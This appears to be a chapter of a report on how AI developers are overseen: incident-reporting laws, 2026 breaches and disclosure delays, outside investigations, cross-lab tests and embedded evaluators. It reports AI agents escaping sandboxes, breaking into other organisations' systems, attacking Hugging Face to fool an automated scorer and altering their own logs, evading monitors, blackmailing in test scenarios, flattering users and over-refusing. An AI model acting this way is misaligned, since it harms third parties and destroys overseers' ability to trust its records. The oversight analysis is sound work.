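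If a search leads to a dismissal, the company should give written reasons and compare the case with earlier ones. When Google dismissed employees over data security in 2019, Fortune (2019) quoted the law professor Jeffrey Hirsch asking whether it had dismissed others for the same conduct. The US labour board later accused Google of breaking the law by spying on workers who were organising and by dismissing two of them, according to Fortune (2020). The accusation was not a ruling, and Google stood by its actions. Written reasons give a dismissed employee more to use in court, but also help an honest employer defend itself.

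### One search with and without safeguards

The table applies the six questions to the search for whoever told the newspaper about the skipped test. In this case, the security team is watching the staff. We assume that the article also revealed a secret design, so the written rule allows a search.

| Question | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Does the watcher see the conduct that matters? | Partly: it sees who had access, but not who told the newspaper | Partly, for the same reason |
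| Do the watched know the rules? | No | Yes, in advance |
| Can the watcher report without punishment? | Uncertain if an investigator thinks the search is targeting a critic | Yes, if the company protects an investigator who takes this to the approver |
| Does the report reach someone independent? | No: it goes to the executives whom the story embarrassed | Yes: an outside director reviews the findings |
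| Must that person answer or act? | No: executives can dismiss someone without written reasons | Yes, with written reasons by a fixed date |
| Can the watched inspect the watcher? | No | Yes, after the case closes, with a way to complain |

The safeguards make the security team answerable for the search but do not make it any better at identifying the source. They also do not make the company answerable for skipping the test. That requires a safety review led by people who are not running the search. The company has to open the review as soon as the article appears and secure the test logs before anyone can alter them. The review need not affect what happens to the leaker, though some managers will object that it rewards her. The model may be just as dangerous no matter who revealed the skipped test.

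## Reporting on one's own safety practices and failures

When an AI developer has promised to run a safety test, an engineer there can complain if her team skips it. The developer wrote the promise, designed the test and decides how much of the result to publish. This self-monitoring can fail. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

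### Who chooses what to measure and what to publish

A developer writes a safety framework, tests each new model against it and publishes the results in a system card at release. Some developers also write risk reports, which cover more than a single release. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. In it, the company weighs the threats against its safeguards and explains whether it will keep developing and deploying its models. Between these publications, staff log incidents, such as a model leaving its test environment, and report some of them to the authorities.

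| Step | Who chooses what to measure | Who chooses what to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company, under headings that the law lists | The company, though California makes large developers publish a framework |
| Tests | The company, and outside evaluators where the EU's rules call for them | The company |
| System card or risk report | The company | The company; Anthropic's board and outside reviewers also see its risk reports |
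| Incident log | The company, which decides what counts as an incident | The company |
| Report to an authority | Lawmakers define the incidents; the company judges whether an event fits | The company decides what else to tell the public |

A company can give a misleading picture through these choices without stating anything false. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic discloses that the model tried to escape its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds Anthropic's explanation that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. Readers can't tell whether Opus 5.5 is more prone to escape than a rival's model, because another company would build a different test. An easier task would also have produced a lower figure. A company can reduce the problem by listing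 in the card every test it planned and explaining why it dropped or changed any of them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes some of these choices away from the company. A developer that signs it agrees to have independent outside evaluators test each new model, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The developer initially decides whether that exception applies. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release.

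### Which reports are compulsory

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover several topics, including how the company assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and secures its model weights. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, both for breaking a framework and for failing to report an incident. Large developers have yearly revenue above $500 million, so one fine would cost them less than 0.2% of it. Several violations would cost more, and an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it in other ways.

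The EU's AI Act covers developers that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless they get a waiver. The code of practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies by other means. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
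|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to stolen weights; a catastrophic risk that comes about; a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls | 15 days after discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
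| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | European AI Office |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | European AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office |

The EU code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days afterward. The developer has to explain the root cause and the chain of events, which makes it harder to send a short notice and do nothing more. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires more detailed frameworks than California does.

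Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but nobody can enforce it in court.

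The accord commits signatories to outside evaluation of their models, which SB 53 does not directly require. But a signatory that dismissed its auditor would not be fined. A company could make this promise enforceable by writing the auditor into its SB 53 framework, which already has to describe how the company works with third parties.

### How long developers took to notice in 2026

The dates below come mostly from the companies' own accounts and from documents that the Australian government released.

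| Incident | The developer found out | It told those affected | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July | 20 July, 9 days later | 20 July, when Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files on 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States | By 12 August, 54 days later | 10 September, 29 days after that | 24 September, after another 14 days |
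| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, starting in April | 24 July, at least 85 days after the earliest case | 27 July, 3 days after that | 30 July, after another 3 days |

The public first heard of the July attack from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed it to an autonomous AI system but did not identify the system's owner. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

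OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. That was 14 days before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 5 July the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let the tests resume. Those leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

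Staff at OpenAI therefore had the information, but it did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. The decision of 27 June was harder to make than it looks now, because monitoring tools raise many alerts and testing would be impossible if each one stopped a test. A developer could send every alert about a model leaving its test environment to one named person, who would have to write down why the test may continue. The next person to see an alert could then read the earlier decisions, and an investigator could later judge whether they were reasonable.

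OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found the three incidents within a day of starting to look. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

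Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved only six runs. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of all runs, and had recognised every incident it came across, its chance of finding at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 0.1)^6 ≈ 47%

A review of a random 10% of runs would have had only a 10% chance of finding an incident that appeared in a single run, as two of the three incidents did. Anthropic has not published the share it sampled, so these figures are only illustrative. A lightweight automated check of every run, followed by human review of the suspicious ones, would use the same staff better.

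Most of the Medicare delay occurred before OpenAI knew of the breach, but the company then took another 29 days to tell anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it emailed an address through which the public sends tips about security flaws. Services Australia, the agency responsible, did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of it. Some of the delay was therefore the government's fault. A developer that breaks into a public agency should telephone the national cybersecurity authority as well as writing to a mailbox. (The commonly quoted total of 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone it was 83.)

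A legal deadline that runs from discovery, as SB 53's do, would have done little to shorten the delays. If OpenAI had told Australia within 15 days of finding the breach, the total delay would have fallen from 83 days to 69. The same deadline would have made no difference to Anthropic, which took at least 85 days to discover its earliest incident and then three days to tell the victims. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to search thoroughly. Lawmakers could add a duty to search the logs at least once a month. With a 15-day reporting limit, the longest delay would then be about 45 days plus the time the search took. Such searches would be expensive, since OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs, but the company has shown that it can do them.

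The Medicare breach might not have triggered a report under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The breach would have qualified only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, which the published facts don't establish. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's emergency services office, not to the Australian government. Reporting laws should require developers to notify the victim too.

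OpenAI has since accepted some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The review may find incidents that stayed hidden longer than any in the table, which includes only incidents already found.

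A developer can notice an incident quickly and still be slow to stop it. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of a model getting around its restrictions during training, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. A developer can find such a fault beforehand by triggering the shutdown on a harmless run.

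### What outside investigators added

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

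Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood also examined the agents' motive. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to a cybersecurity test within hours of finding each other. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers as legitimately obtained. As part of this, they made a large effort to alter the logs of their own actions. Many press reports instead described an attempt to steal the answers, and OpenAI's own summary named looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

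The difference matters for self-monitoring because a developer that thinks its agents were trying to get the answers will hide the answers better. If the agents were trying to fool the scorer, the developer also has to protect its logs, because it relies on those logs to find out what its models did. OpenAI also mentions the agents' reasoning about the scorer, so the two reports differ more in what they emphasize than in the facts they give.

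OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out the sighting in May, the alert in June, the repairs of 5 July and the discovery on 20 July. The public knows about the missed warnings only because OpenAI chose to report them, which is to its credit, but no independent investigator has published a check of that account. A better period would start at the first known warning and end when the company told the victim. METR stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it marked. An investigator who can't negotiate a wider period should at least be as open about the limits on what it could examine as METR was about redactions.

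Other outsiders found incidents without the company's invitation. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki only after a report on 4 September said a swarm of agents had taken over the site to exchange messages. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, announced in August that it had documented 19 actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its own testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) includes these among cases where models tried, sometimes successfully, to compromise other organisations' systems.

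The Decoder reports that METR now wants every developer to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's investigation. A useful log needs separate dates for the event, the first alert, the moment someone understood it and the notice to the victim, because a single date per incident would hide most of the delays above.

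### What counts as an incident

In September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Examples included bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes and trying to evade monitors. Many of the incidents had not become public, and Mills's unnamed sources expected the total to grow.

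The figure counts a much broader category than the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. It includes unsuccessful attempts and some tests in which the company was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the company. The total also means little without the number of runs. Twenty thousand incidents would be 4% of 500,000 runs but 0.4% of five million, and Mills's sources put the number of runs at a company at hundreds of thousands or more. By contrast, the July breaches involved six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

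A board needs a count that includes failed attempts, because they show what a more capable model might manage later. An outside organisation mainly needs to know whether a model broke into its systems. A single total makes both hard to see, so a company should publish successful and unsuccessful attempts separately, with the number of runs and whether the behaviour occurred in a test meant to provoke it.

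OpenAI published rules for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, along with six reports. Cases that affect a third party go on a slow track, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware points out that the Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for over a month. A delay can be justified when a description would help others exploit a weakness that the victim has not fixed, but under these rules the public may wait longest to learn about the cases that matter most to outsiders.

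Sam Altman said the disclosures were slow because OpenAI needed to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" and work with affected organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. That is a good reason to delay a full public account, but not to leave a victim uninformed for 29 days. Less than two weeks later, Kwon told the Australian inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

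### How companies weakened their promises to pause

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to stop developing a model that becomes too dangerous. An outside panel that reviewed AI companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Those concerns might have affected how harshly the panel judged the changes, but anyone can check its conclusion by comparing the old and new frameworks.

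Anthropic gave the clearest reasons for its changes. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and said the new version reflected its current understanding of AI and how to reduce catastrophic risks. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, Anthropic distinguished slowing down one company from slowing the whole field, which it thinks requires coordination between governments and industry. Axios gives no explanation from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their changes, though competition affects them similarly.

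The competitive argument has some force, since a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones without making the world safer. But if every developer promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, at most one would have to pause at any one time, because two companies can't both be well ahead of each other, and none would have to when the leading companies were close together.

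SB 53 fines companies for breaking their safety promises, so a modest framework is now safer for a company than an ambitious one. This could explain some of the four companies' changes, but it fits Anthropic's poorly. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other regulations. Two months later it weakened the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it did not regard as the document the law enforces.

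Keeping two documents lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it falls short. But staff and outsiders may not know which promises are binding. An engineer at Anthropic who believes that a skipped test broke the law should first check whether the compliance framework promised it. A company can make this check unnecessary by marking each commitment as legally binding or voluntary. Lawmakers can reduce companies' incentive to promise little by specifying more of what a framework must contain, as New York has done.

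Companies still paused work in 2026 despite their weaker promises. After the July incidents, Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, higher-risk training environments. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pauses delayed the companies' work, and they may have been better suited to the problem than a threshold written years earlier. But the companies chose when to stop and what would be enough to resume. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise to pause at a stated test result, but they have no comparable way to challenge a company that says it is now confident.

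### Models that stay inside the company

An unreleased OpenAI research model was primarily responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the model, so it would not normally have published a system card for it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap, focusing on models that developers use for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core systems. A fault in such a model could affect later models as well as the company's computers.

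The law requires some reporting on these models, but much of it goes to officials. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU code requires developers to describe how they use a model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployments or make public. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, and suggest starting with four questions:

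1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the models on sale?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Their longer list includes how long models work without human direction, how many employees have access, which uses the company forbids and what share of its computing goes to internal models. Developers have published some of this information. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it ran a 24-hour alignment test before giving staff wide access to one model. But developers don't regularly publish a consistent set of answers, so the public can't track changes from quarter to quarter.

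Developers have reasons to object to disclosure beyond the usual concerns about trade secrets and security. A description of a company's monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it, and news that one company had shifted much of its computing to automated research might push others to hurry. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside evaluators. This would protect most secrets, but the public would have to trust that the regulators or evaluators had read the details and would act on them.

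A harder objection is that a company that must publish what it finds may investigate itself less thoroughly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential to make companies more open with them. That would be reasonable for early suspicions and minor faults. For a breach that affects other people, confidentiality would cause the same delay Australia complained about.

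Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because published frameworks leave a record that regulators can use against them later. That record discourages lying only if a regulator eventually learns the facts, and it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. At the end of June, an honest summary of OpenAI's internal risks could easily have left out the message board, because staff who had seen it did not yet understand what it meant. A report on internal models should therefore state what share of their runs the company monitored, how it monitored them and which alerts it decided not to act on. Without this information, a regulator can't tell whether a quarter with no reported incidents was safe or unmonitored.

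## Letting rivals and resident evaluators check a developer

A rival developer can run tests that a company never thought to run on its own model, and has no reason to make the results look better than they are. An evaluator who works inside the company can also read training records and ask staff why they skipped a test. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and in autumn 2026 both began letting evaluators work on site.

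### How Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

To set up an exchange, two developers agree which models to test, give each other access and relax the filters that would block the test questions. They run the tests, show each other the results to correct mistakes, and publish. They also have to choose the tests. A shared set makes the results easier to compare, but each company can prepare for it. Anthropic and OpenAI each used its own tests with few changes, and both published on 27 August 2025.

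Both companies tested models through the API, the interface that programmers use, and relaxed some of its safety filters. The tests therefore showed how the models themselves would behave, without the further safeguards that someone using ChatGPT might have met. An exchange today would need stricter containment, because in August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. OpenAI also noted that some cyber tests deliberately run with lowered safeguards.

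Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and Claude also scored the answers, nearly always without seeing which model had written them. On most tests, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as for bomb recipes, when the tester's standing instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users and praising them too readily. In invented scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

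OpenAI (2025) tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They refused to answer up to 70% of questions meant to provoke false statements, which prevented errors but made them less useful.

Anthropic and OpenAI each criticised the other's models and found some of them better than its own, which is evidence against a quiet agreement to be lenient. But the results don't support ranking the models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up built for Claude, where GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using software tools in about 6% of transcripts. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from people who had been attacking OpenAI's models, so Claude may have resisted them partly because they weren't designed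 for it.

Anthropic could not use tests that required reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning, whereas OpenAI quoted some of Claude's. Neither company examined the other's unreleased models, training or release decisions. A rival with this level of access might find a fault that the developer missed by skipping a test, but it would not learn that the developer had skipped the test. All six models were already on sale, so no finding could have delayed their release.

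The companies swapped results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. Companies that copy this arrangement should agree in advance that the evaluated company may correct facts and add a reply but may not delete findings. They should also set the publication date before either side sees its results, so that the company that did worse can't stall.

Either company can also withdraw access. After the tests, but before the results were published, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

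It is unclear whether the two have repeated the exchange. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they require a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the test materials would reach more developers. A company can also test rivals' public models without an agreement. Anthropic describes research, led by participants in its fellowship programme, that tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios. Testing without an agreement avoids negotiation, but the rival has no reason to relax its filters and makes no commitment to respond.

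### What rivals tell each other in private

Developers share more sensitive warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted misuse, and dangerous capabilities. If one company finds a jailbreak that works on several models, it can warn the other members before attackers discover it.

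Members see these warnings, while the public mostly sees the Forum's general papers on method. Secrecy makes sense only until every affected company has fixed the fault. The Forum could then publish what kind of fault it was, when the first member reported it and how long each company took to fix it. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a warning led to a repair.

Competition law is another reason for caution. Rivals who meet to discuss safety could also swap prices or release plans, or agree to hold back products, and large companies could agree on tests that smaller ones can't afford. The 2025 exchange avoided most of these risks because the models were on public sale and both companies published their findings. Private warnings have a precedent in computer security. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of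 cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. A go-between can also remove commercial details before passing on a warning.

These replies are weaker if two developers agree to delay their next models until both pass a safety test, because customers would have fewer products to choose from in the meantime, however good the reason. The companies could ask the competition authorities for an opinion first, or lawmakers could require the test for all developers so that rivals don't need an agreement.

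### When only the accuser holds the logs

A developer can also monitor a rival without the rival's agreement. Some developers accuse competitors of distillation, which in this case means sending a model questions in bulk and training their own models on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic had the logs but could not see what the companies had trained their models on. The companies could not inspect the logs to challenge how Anthropic had linked the accounts to them.

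Heavy traffic alone is weak evidence of misuse, because testing can also produce it. For one set of scores in the 2025 exchange, Anthropic used about 1,000 conversations with 16 replies each from the tested model and 250 with 40 replies each, or roughly 26,000 replies per model. Many of the requests were alarming. OpenAI knew who was sending them and why, but without the agreement it could have mistaken them for an attack or an attempt to copy its models.

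A developer that accuses a rival of copying has good reason to keep its detection methods secret, because copiers could use them to avoid detection. It also has a commercial interest in making the rival look guilty. The accuser could let an independent examiner check a sample of its logs in confidence, and the accused company could show the same examiner its training records. Outsiders would also learn something if the accused company refused.

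### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they could follow models through training, speak to staff and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with this access could find a skipped test that no rival would see.

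Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team such access. The six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors, the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

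| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run at first; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff it may speak to |
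| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

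Interviews are a poor substitute for reading Slack if the company chooses whom to interview. Suppose 20 of 1,000 employees know about a skipped test and the assessors may speak to 30 people. If OpenAI picked those 30 at random, the chance that at least one knew would be about 46%. If it picked managers who had no contact with the test, the chance could be close to zero, even if nobody meant to hide anything. Assessors can ask to speak to others, but they need to know whom to ask for.

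An employee who approaches Apollo herself takes a greater risk. If she is not on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the company learns that she tried. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues now worry the company will search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputes his account. A safer rule would let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence and have the assessor check what she says against the records.

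### Who chooses, who pays and who edits

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike banks, both AI companies choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Bank inspectors also work for an authority that can punish the bank.

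Payment can also make an evaluator dependent on the developer. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued against other significant business ties with the companies they assess. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, which would make them more independent but limit the work to what donors will support. A levy on all large developers, distributed by a third party, would avoid both problems.

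The most heated negotiations were over publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports.

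Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can challenge them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Newer evaluators have less freedom to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of part of a risk report. At OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps office rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI block a true statement if there is no written record of it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

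Evaluators may hold back even when the developer has no veto. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that, while drafting, editing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face attack, they considered the risk that it would deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. They stood by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it shows how the hope of another invitation can affect a report.

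METR's report of 5 November on the pace of research at Anthropic shows how much a company can remove from an evaluation without changing its conclusion. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this progress. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, but a second evaluator or a government official could still read the full version and say whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

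That study began before the commitment to embed evaluators and was separate from it. By early December, METR's resident team had been at Anthropic for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's assessments had barely begun, so it is too early to judge the resident evaluators by their findings.

### The six questions applied

| Question | 2025 exchange | Forum | Copying accusation | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
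|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the watcher see the conduct that matters? | Only the behaviour of public models | Only what members share | It sees the queries but not the rival's training | Mostly | Only within each agreed scope |
| Do the watched know the rules? | Yes | Yes | Partly: terms of service are public, detection methods are not | Yes | Yes |
| Can the watcher report without punishment? | Mostly, though the rival can end access | Uncertain | Yes | Partly: Anthropic can't veto findings but can end the arrangement | Partly, for a similar reason |
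| Does the report reach someone independent? | Yes, the public | No, other members | Sometimes, if the accuser publishes | Yes, the public, with redactions | Yes for most; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI |
| Must that person answer or act? | No | No known duty | No | No known duty | No known duty |
| Can the watched inspect the watcher? | Yes, each tests the other | Partly, as fellow members | No | Partly, through disclosed methods and limits | Partly, for the same reason |

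Publishing a finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, but a contract could require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date and send both the finding and the answer to the board and a regulator. A court has stronger powers, because a judge in a lawsuit can order OpenAI to produce relevant internal messages, including Slack messages that its own assessors are not allowed to read. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week it announced the assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

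## Tracking developers' promises from outside

Outsiders can check whether a developer keeps its public promises, even if they can't read its messages or question its staff. In April 2026, for example, a volunteer who contributes to the online forum LessWrong followed one of Anthropic's promises through the release of Claude Mythos. Organisations with more people grade many promises at many companies, but neither they nor volunteers can make a developer reply.

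### How a volunteer checks a promise

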